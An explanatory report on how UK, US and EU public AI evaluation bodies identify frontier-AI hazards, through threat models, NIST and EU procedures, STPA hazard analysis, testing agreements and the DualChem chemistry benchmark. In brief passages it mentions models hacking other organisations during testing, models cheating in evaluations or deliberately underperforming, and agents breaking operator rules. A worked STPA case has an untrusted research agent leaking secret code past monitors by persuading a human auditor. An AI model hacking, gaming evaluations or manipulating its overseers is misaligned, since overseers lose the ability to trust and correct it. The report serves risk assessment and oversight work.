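# How government AI evaluation bodies coordinate the identification of risks from frontier AI

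## What is risk identification, and which public bodies do it?

Before a company releases a new frontier AI model, someone has to decide what to test it for. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. These models can write software, explain laboratory procedures and argue political cases, so nobody has time to test everything they might do. Several governments now run technical bodies that help decide what to test for. The oldest is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States has a counterpart inside its standards agency, and the European Union has an office that can fine companies.

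A hazard that nobody names before testing starts will probably go untested, however good the tests are, because each test takes time. Suppose a company is a few weeks from releasing a model that writes code much better than its last one. It could test whether the model helps people break into computer networks or make a pathogen, manipulates users, or escapes its operators' control. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account from its first year of work, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual work by specialists take another week or two. The deepest tier uses full teams of experts, and sometimes trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model, and can last several weeks. The institute described the tiers as an ideal it was still working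 towards, and judged human trials too slow to run for every capability of concern.

### Hazards, threat models and thresholds

Risk identification is the first step of risk assessment. It involves finding and describing hazards, and the ways they could lead to harm, before estimating how likely or severe the harm is. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model's ability to help someone attack a computer network. Much of the work is writing threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would make a difference. UK AISI's staff call this work risk modelling and talk about mapping "pathways to harm".

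Suppose someone at the company writes that a person with little training could use the new model to find a flaw in a water utility's control software, write a program that exploits the flaw, and shut off the pumps. This description identifies a risk without using any numbers. Estimating the risk comes next, and involves working out how often the model finds flaws of this kind, how many people would try such an attack, and how many homes would lose water and for how long. Reducing the risk is a separate task. The company might train the model to refuse such requests, check who holds the accounts that make them, or delay the release. Measures like these, which stop or limit harmful use or behaviour of a model, are called safeguards.

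Mistakes at the first step carry through to the later ones. If the threat model covers only novices, testers will write the prompts a novice would write, as the AI Security Institute recommends for that threat. The risk estimate then leaves out skilled attackers who could use the model to save months of work, and the company may choose safeguards that stop only novices.

The "who or what" can also be the model itself, so a threat model that includes only criminals does not cover every case. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

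Once testers have a threat model, they can design a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. They often reduce or remove the model's safeguards for these tests, because attackers sometimes get past safeguards and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done. Testers also try to draw out abilities by rewording prompts, training the model further on the subject, or giving it tools such as internet access. This is called elicitation, and it is hard for testers to know when they have done enough. UK AISI's staff wrote that they had a long way to go before they could claim to draw out as much capability as a well-motivated attacker might.

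A low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability being tested or that the testers failed to bring it out. The AI Security Institute found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a weak result in one area is poor evidence about the others. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so evaluators use a harmless stand-in task. They must then show, with the help of domain experts, that success at this task is evidence of the dangerous ability.

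Developers try to decide in advance how to respond to a worrying score by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. That paper uses the term "risk threshold", which describes an unacceptable level of harm, such as a significant increase in cyberattacks or fraud. Testers can check a capability threshold more directly because it describes what the model can do, but they need a threat model to connect that ability to any harm. UK AISI's staff wrote that without rigorous risk modelling, they "cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks".

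The UK paper acknowledged that no set of tests fixed in advance was likely to detect every identified risk reliably. It suggested supplementing the tests with unexpected observations, expert forecasts and information from other developers. It also suggested a new assessment whenever a model changes substantially, for instance when it gains access to new tools, so risk identification would have to continue after release.

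### The public bodies, and what they call themselves

The institutions date from the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued the *Emerging processes* paper, which listed nine optional practices. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, began building its team in November. The United States established its own AI Safety Institute the same year within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce.

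The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office in January 2024 to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. When the Commission presented the office's structure, EUbusiness reported that the AI safety unit would focus on identifying "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up institutes during 2024, and France followed in early 2025. All five belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which governments compare their testing methods.

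On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, Kyle wanted the name to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

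The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. In its first year it was already testing for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, societal impacts and autonomous behaviour, and testing how strong safeguards were. The research areas that the AI Security Institute lists today still include how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, which goes beyond a narrow idea of national security.

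The US body has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems. A few days earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said that people want somewhere to go to ask "Has someone checked out this model?" and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

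The latest name includes the president's new term for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the White House unveiled an executive order on 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence", the term Donald Trump prefers. By 12 October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) was using the current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

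The stated remit barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats, almost word for word, the duties to work with other agencies and represent US interests abroad that ETCentric listed in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI's other tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and checking foreign systems for hidden backdoors.

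NIST says that CAISI will focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A hazard that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as a future model that resists its operators, fits this wording poorly. But CAISI's staff may interpret the word broadly. They have published research on models that cheat in evaluations, and NIST has announced their guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, which is hard to write without considering models that misbehave.

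Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, require measures that reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

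The bodies' resources do not correspond to their powers. The UK institute, a research organisation inside a government department, has by far the larger budget of the two national bodies. Its parent department's spending plan, DSIT (2025), gives it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The US body, CAISI, is in the same country as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in early November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

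The published staff numbers for the AI Office are harder to reconcile. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 in late July. A few days later, ABC News reported that 38 more people were joining the office, though some of these counts may overlap. All of these figures look small beside the minimum of 160 people that a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

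| | UK AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Budget or staff | £60m planned for 2026/27, before the new money; over 100 technical staff | $10m a year | Over 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit |
| Legal powers over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information and model access, require risk reduction and impose fines |
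| Source of access to models | Agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies | Legal right since August 2026, as well as cooperation |

### Why no one can do it alone

In the water company example, the developer can count how often its model finds a flaw in control software, and it knows how it trained the model and which safeguards it plans to add. It is much less likely to know whether finding flaws is what holds real attackers back. Many attackers may already be able to find flaws but struggle to reach the pumps' network from outside. A security agency may know this because it watches such groups and investigates their attacks, but it did not build the model. Academic and independent researchers know how to design a fair trial or check an automated grader against human experts, but they usually have access to neither the unreleased model nor the secret intelligence.

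Secrecy makes risk identification harder, but it also gives public bodies a reason to cooperate. The AI Security Institute has noted that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might follow them. An agency cannot simply share this information with a company, but a public body with cleared staff can turn some of it into a test and run the test on the company's model. In the UK, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. In the US, the remit of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation includes developing evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

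Developers also have a limited view of one another. The UK government advised them to exchange information with industry, academia and government about what comparable models can do, and to consider what their own model could do when combined with other companies' models or tools. A developer can test some of these combinations, but it cannot test a competitor's unreleased model. A government body that sees several companies' models before release is better placed to notice when all the models start to pass a test for the same worrying capability.

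UK AISI's staff count freedom from conflicts of interest among the main benefits of outside evaluators, both in choosing which risks to evaluate and in testing for them. A company that chooses the risks and judges its own test results can leave out an inconvenient risk without acting in bad faith, because nobody involved has a reason to raise it. However, the same staff thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

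Public bodies also choose which risks to look for, and their choices differ. The UK institute has set bias aside. CAISI focuses on risks that can be demonstrated. The European Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two go well beyond the examples in CAISI's remit. The company with the new coding model would find that all three bodies cover cyberattacks, but whether it should test for manipulation or discrimination depends a good deal on which public body is asking.

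## How is a list of hazards drawn up?

A company that wants to find the hazards in a new model can start from two published procedures, one American and one European. The American one covers deliberate misuse. The European one also covers harms that nobody intends. Neither tells a developer when its list is long enough, but together they suggest a sequence of steps:

1. List the harms that the model might contribute to.
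2. Name the person, group or failure behind each harm.
3. Write out the pathway from the first action to the harm.
4. Find the step that stops most attempts today.
5. Ask whether the model removes that obstacle.
6. Choose a test that would show whether it does.
7. Record what the team left out, and why.

In practice, teams will move back and forth between causes, events and consequences. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most methods for finding hazards turn up all three at the same time.

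### The American and European procedures

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set out the American procedure in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), better known as NIST AI 800-1. A "dual-use" model is one built for ordinary work that could also help someone do serious harm. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The comment period for the second draft closed that March.

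NIST does not seem to have finished its guidelines on managing misuse risk. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* gives their status as "processing consultation", and NIST's news list in early December 2026 shows the second draft but no final version. So the main US procedure for anticipating misuse is a voluntary draft that is nearly two years old. It rests partly on an executive order that Donald Trump revoked five days after the draft came out.

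Identifying risks is the first of seven objectives in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance, which asks developers to start before they train a model. Developers can't test the model at that stage, so they have to forecast its abilities from "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar abilities. The institute recommends choosing proxies that many people have used and studied, and collecting evidence on how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards work. If a less capable model already presents a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize that risk when measuring the new model. The developer should also test more often during training where the forecast is uncertain.

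The developer then writes "threat profiles", the institute's name for threat models of deliberate misuse. Each profile describes the actor, the chain of tasks, the AI model's part in each task and the resulting harm. One ability can need several profiles because a criminal group and a government, for example, might both want a model that finds software flaws but would use it differently.

Finally, the developer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, which strictly speaking goes beyond identification. The institute is interested only in marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what people could already do with existing tools.

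The draft leaves out accidents. It also does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination, as CDT (2025), a US digital rights group, noted in its comments. US agencies have since partly filled the first gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, has ten voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures without being told to by the operator or an attacker. The document mostly covers preparing for and dealing with such incidents, and gives no method for discovering new ones.

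The European procedure is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that follows the chapter has to consider four risks, even if its staff think some of them far-fetched: harmful manipulation; cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also lists other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, drawing on what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and decides which are systemic based on their nature and sources. For every risk identified in either way, it then writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

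The Code directs developers to look for sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues list its categories as capabilities, propensities, affordances and other sources such as the model's configuration and context. A propensity is something the model tends to do, such as making up facts, and an affordance is something its surroundings allow it to do, such as running programs or sending email.

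Each procedure can miss some hazards. The American forecast follows the technology because it begins with what similar models can already do, but a hazard with no precedent in those models is easy to miss. The European list makes it hard for a company to skip any of the four listed risks, even an awkward one. Any other risk has to be identified through the second route, in which the developer both searches for risks and decides which ones count.

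### From a harm to a test

In the example of the company whose new model is much better at writing code, staff can get candidate harms from existing catalogues. One of the largest, the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has more than 1,700 entries, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). A list that long helps staff check that they haven't forgotten something obvious, but it is no use as a test plan, and its length can make people think it is complete.

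Databases of past incidents are more concrete. But many depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the incidents that got attention, which may not be the most likely or the most severe. They also leave out anything that hasn't happened yet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests another way to find hazards, which is to let outside experts experiment freely with early versions of the model.

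Many developers do a poor job of describing who might misuse their models. In April 2026, Zhang read the published safety policies of twelve developers, looking for descriptions of actors who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One company, Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and some described no actor at all. Zhang proposes that a description should cover six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

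These details can change a test result a great deal. Suppose a model solves a task on 3% of its tries (an invented figure), and that each try is independent. An attacker who can try five times has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who can try a hundred times has about a 95% chance. Testers therefore can't say whether the model is dangerous until they have decided which attacker to worry about.

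When a harm has no attacker, the team has to name a failure instead, such as an agent exceeding its instructions or an administrator giving it access to too many systems.

Next comes the pathway. Harm often requires a whole chain of tasks to succeed, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a model may help with only some of them. This is easiest to see with numbers, and all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year to break into the networks that control water pumps, and 2% of the attempts succeed without any help from a model. That makes four successful intrusions a year. Each attempt has three stages:

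- Attackers find a usable flaw in 80% of attempts.
- Of those who find one, 5% reach the network that runs the pumps.
- Of those who reach it, 50% finish before staff notice and stop them.

Multiplying the three gives 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2%. The second stage stops by far the most attempts.

If the new model found a flaw every time, the overall success rate would rise only from 2% to 2.5%, or one extra intrusion a year, even though the model would get a perfect score on a flaw-finding test and might well alarm the testers. A different model might do nothing for the first stage but raise the success rate at the second from 5% to 12.5%. That would raise the overall rate to 5%, and the number of successful intrusions from 4 to 10 a year. Yet its test results would look unimpressive, because it would still fail at the second stage seven times out of eight.

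So the company should test the second stage first, although the 5% is probably the figure it knows least about. In some pathways, software cannot remove the main obstacle. The institute notes that existing protections, such as controls on physical materials, may matter much more than anything a model does.

For the second stage, a suitable test might put the model in a simulated network and measure how often it gets from the outside to the control system. The institute recommends starting with cheap tests that could show that a model lacks the ability, and paying for slower, more precise ones if those are inconclusive or worrying. Testers should also allow for any gap between their own effort and what a real attacker could put in.

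If the threat is a person using the model as an assistant, the company needs to measure uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model than without it. The usual method is a trial with and without the model, and CAISSI is working on guidance for such studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

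Uplift on one stage may add little to the overall risk. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices with access to several models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. How much this adds to the risk depends on whether a lack of such knowledge is what holds people back, which the trial was not designed to test.

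### From a test score to a risk

Even a perfect test of the right stage would measure only the success rate. To calculate the risk, the company would have to multiply that rate by the number of attempts, which the model may also change. The table continues the invented example.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 2% | 4 |
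| Model, same number of attempts | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Model attracts new attackers | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Fewer people try | 80 | 5% | 4 |

The model's test score would be the same in the last three rows. In the third row, intrusions rise by 21 a year. Only 6 of these come from the higher success rate on the original 200 attempts, and the other 15 come from 300 attempts that nobody would have made before. In the last row, there are as many intrusions as there were without the model, perhaps because the police have arrested the most active groups.

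This is why the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to consider how many malicious actors there are, what they want, and whether they could carry out the attack. It also suggests comparing earlier predictions with what people later did with similar models. The table still doesn't show severity. Ten intrusions that each stop one pump for an hour may matter less than one that cuts off a city for a week.

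The choice of baseline can also hide a risk. Suppose the company had released three models over two years, raising the success rate from 2% to 3%, then 4%, then 5%. Each release would add two intrusions a year compared with the model before it, which might look tolerable every time. Compared with a world without the models, the yearly total would have risen from 4 to 10. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They report that developers use several different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Under the American draft, developers should take existing models into account when they set the baseline. That makes sense for measuring what one release adds, but it will not reveal a slow build-up across many releases.

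### Methods from other industries

Engineers in older industries such as chemicals, aviation and rail have methods for finding hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. A workshop may still produce a good list, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the participants considered a particular possibility.

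The simplest of the older methods is HAZID (hazard identification), a guided brainstorming session usually held early in a project. For the coding model, the company might invite its own engineers, a security specialist and someone who runs a water network. A facilitator would take them through the system part by part. For each hazard, the group would note what could cause it, what it might lead to, and which safeguards exist or could be added. HAZID is quick and needs little data, but its results depend heavily on who takes part. A group with nobody from a water company might overlook hazards involving the pumps.

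Related methods give the group more structure. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), participants apply fixed words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Applied to a safety monitor, "less" might lead someone to ask what happens if the monitor sees only half of an agent's actions. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), participants divide a system into parts and ask how each could fail. Fishbone analysis works backwards from a bad outcome to its possible causes.

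Many of these methods look for a part that fails or departs from its design. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is meant for harms that arise even when every part works as designed, because people, software and organisations interact in unsafe ways. An analyst goes through four stages:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which conditions of the system could lead to them. In STPA, these conditions are the hazards.
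2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back to each controller.
3. Take each control action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. The controller might not take it, might take it when it does harm, might take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or might stop too soon or carry on too long.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.

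Mylius tried this on an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the loss to prevent is the agent leaking the company's secret code. As safeguards, other models monitor the agent, a human auditor checks suspicious work, software resets the agent's memory between tasks, and a team can shut the system down. The analysis started with 18 hazards, and Mylius followed one through to the end, working out possible causes for four unsafe actions.

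Some of the causes were technical. A bug could make the memory reset fail unnoticed, because nothing in the system confirms that a reset has worked. Other causes involved people. The agent could persuade the auditor to approve suspicious work, and no second person would check the decision. In another scenario, the safety team notices an attempt to send out code but delays the shutdown, because the company is in a hurry to finish its research and the team lacks the authority to insist.

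The delayed shutdown is the best argument for STPA. No test of the model alone would find this problem, because the weakness is in how the company makes decisions. A HAZID session might find it, if someone present was willing to raise it in front of the managers. An analyst using STPA would find it as a matter of routine, because the method involves asking what happens if each control action, including a shutdown, comes too late.

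But the study is weaker evidence that STPA is better than what companies do now. Mylius compared the results with an earlier outline of a safety argument for the same scenario, which was not meant to be exhaustive, so it is not very surprising that STPA found causes the outline had left out. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find these causes just as well. The analysis covered one scenario and no real system, and its qualitative results don't show how likely any of the failures are.

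Another common objection to STPA is its cost. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that probably led to at least four major incidents that could have been prevented had the defects been found earlier. The pilot shows that STPA can be affordable at a large software company, but it dealt with keeping online services running, so it doesn't show how much STPA would find in a frontier model. Mylius suggests that an AI company try STPA on one threat model, track the cost, and compare the results with the hazards its current methods have found. We would learn far more from such a trial than from another worked example.

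### Should the list start from capabilities?

Ziosi and colleagues found that company safety frameworks focus mostly on capabilities, such as helping with weapons or automating AI research, and on a few propensities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. Companies pay less systematic attention to affordances and to where people will use the model.

A list of capabilities can hide large differences in risk. The coding model might be used in a chat window, where a person reads its answers and decides what to do with them. Or an engineer might connect it to the pumps' control network and let it run commands overnight. Its underlying abilities are the same in both cases, so the list would be the same too. Capabilities are also a poor guide to some harms that do not show up in a model's performance. Ziosi and colleagues give risks to fundamental rights as an example.

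There are practical reasons to start from capabilities. Companies have only a few weeks for testing, capabilities are among the easier things to test, and a short list of catastrophic possibilities keeps attention on the worst ones. Even Mylius, who wants companies to be more systematic, thinks they should concentrate on hazards of particular concern if their threat modelling has already found some. I think a short list is a reasonable place to start, but it becomes a problem when nobody looks beyond it.

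Ziosi and colleagues class the neglect of affordances and deployment as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that experts broadly agree both should be considered but companies do not yet do so in practice. They treat two other problems as harder. Methods such as HAZOP were designed for bounded, predictable systems and may not work for a general-purpose model whose effects depend on how thousands of other organisations use it. Experts also have not agreed on how to judge a safeguard without a long record of use, which matters because a team that assumes a safeguard will work may see a hazard as minor.

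Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are more confident in the older methods. They come from safety assurance, the field concerned with showing that aircraft, power stations and similar systems are safe enough to use. They doubt that many of its quantitative methods will transfer to frontier AI, but they think its basic discipline will, including looking for hazards from the start of design until a system goes out of use. They say that much of the work on safety arguments for frontier AI concentrates on the decision to release a model. The American draft is closer to their view, since it has developers identify possible misuse before training begins.

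Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides what counts as a hazard. Some AI safety researchers limit their analysis to catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches that level. By the usual definition, it is a hazard from the beginning, because severity is estimated later. A damage threshold can help a company decide what to test first, but using the threshold to decide what goes on the list means estimating a risk before identifying it.

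### Recording what the team left out

No company can test everything on its list, so the last step is to write down what it dropped. Safety engineers track unresolved hazards in a hazard log, which may link each one to the actions meant to reduce it. A risk register is similar, and Ziosi and colleagues say it should also show the scope and assumptions behind the list, the methods the team used, and how the list has changed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to document how they chose their threat profiles, why they thought the coverage was adequate, and how they will update the list.

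An invented entry for the coding model might read: "The model might persuade water company staff to hand over passwords. We did not test this before release because a trial with human participants would take too long. We assume the model is no more persuasive than our last one. We will review this decision if early users report otherwise, or before we give the model access to email." Someone outside the company could disagree with that decision and would know which assumption to check.

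## How do public bodies bring developers and researchers together?

Outsiders need to see a company's risk register before they can question its assumptions, and they often need to try the model too. Public bodies use several channels for this exchange, which differ mostly in how much a developer is willing to reveal through them. A company might give an unreleased model to a few government testers, but it would be unlikely to describe that model's weaknesses in a public comment to NIST.

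| Channel | Who takes part | What they exchange | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | A government body and one developer | Access to models, in return for findings and advice | Evaluations and changes to models |
| Research agreement | A government body and a company or non-profit | Expert knowledge and staff time | New tests and methods |
| NIST consortium | Companies, universities and other organisations | Methods, data and expertise | Draft standards and templates |
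| Workshop | Invited speakers | Experience and proposals | Slides and ideas for guidance |
| Public consultation | Anyone who wants to write in | Comments on a draft | A revised draft |

### Testing agreements

In August 2024, the US government announced its first agreements with developers, a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute (now CAISI) to get the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and each company would also study how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its UK counterpart.

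On 5 May 2026 the US body, CAISI, added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identified those earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI.

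NIST's stated purpose for this work in 2024 was safety research "across a range of risk areas". In 2026 it narrowed the focus by putting national security first, but added the goal of giving the government a clear understanding of international AI competition. Knowing how far ahead a rival country is may be useful to a government, but it doesn't help a developer identify what could go wrong with its model. Both descriptions come from press releases, so the wording may have changed more than the work.

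Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from several agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. By May 2026, the US body had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

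In return, companies mostly get advice. NIST said the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. A company that learns about a dangerous ability before release can retrain the model or add a safeguard, which is harder once customers depend on the model. NIST mentioned no payment or safety certificate in either announcement. It also didn't say how long the evaluators would have, or whether a company must act on what they find.

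Testers who have access only to a company's model can check for the hazards they have already thought of. To discover what the company overlooked, they would also want its threat models and its record of what it decided not to test. NIST did not specify either when it described the information-sharing.

In August 2026, the White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

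The UK also uses memoranda of understanding. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced one with the AI Security Institute, under which the company shares access to its models, data and ideas, and the two publish reports together. They also planned joint research on topics such as how to monitor a model's reasoning. This memorandum looks more like a research partnership than the 2026 US agreements, in which testing for national security comes first. The UK government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are broader because they also cover using the companies' AI in public services.

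### DualChem, a test built jointly

A government body that needs a new test can build it with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and governments, signed one with the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The agreement produced DualChem, a set of chemistry questions that Scale announced on 28 October 2026.

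Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI and other government experts then helped decide the benchmark's scope and question categories. Chemistry experts, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management, according to Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026).

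The DualChem test uses ambiguous questions that might come from either a graduate student with a failed experiment or someone trying to make a weapon. It measures whether a model can answer them and whether it detects the possible misuse. Most safety tests instead make plainly harmful requests and count the refusals.

Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but still gave a substantive answer in most cases. Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying the risk and refusing. Models' ratings of how severe the dual-use risk was also matched expert judgments poorly.

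An answer to a flagged question isn't necessarily a mistake. If 1,000 people asked how to purify a certain compound and two of them meant harm, a model that refused would stop those two but also turn away 998 students and chemists. Whether refusing is better depends on how much harm the two could do with the answer and how much the others would lose without it. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find this pattern. That is more worrying than the number of questions the models answered, because a safeguard that relies on a model's judgment only works if that judgment is reasonably good.

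DualChem is weaker evidence about uplift. Sehwag said the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain, but someone with a chemistry degree is not a novice. The gain of 16 percentage points is large, raising scores to one and a half times what people scored alone. A novice might gain more, having more to learn, or less, being unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

People with a model also scored about the same as the average model by itself, and well below the best one. This comparison is rough because it depends on which models they used, but there is a similar result in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the trial mentioned earlier, found that models made novices about four times as accurate, but that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Novices using models still beat experts on three of the four tests that had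 expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual use.

These tasks were all done at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble recovering a virus from genetic material. Researchers randomly assigned them to use language models or only the internet. About four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the main tasks, a difference well within chance. Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect, so it is much stronger evidence that the tasks were hard than that the models were useless.

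In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that a cause was the wrong advice the models had often given. Such results are usually attributed to tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up only by practice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same work, so wrong advice is becoming less of an obstacle, but only another laboratory trial would show whether novices now succeed.

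*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. DualChem results are far from such an estimate. They can show that one model knows more than another, or that a safeguard has stopped working since the last version, but not whether someone could buy the materials, do the work without an accident, or avoid the police. An evaluator would need a threat model to say which of these is the main obstacle.

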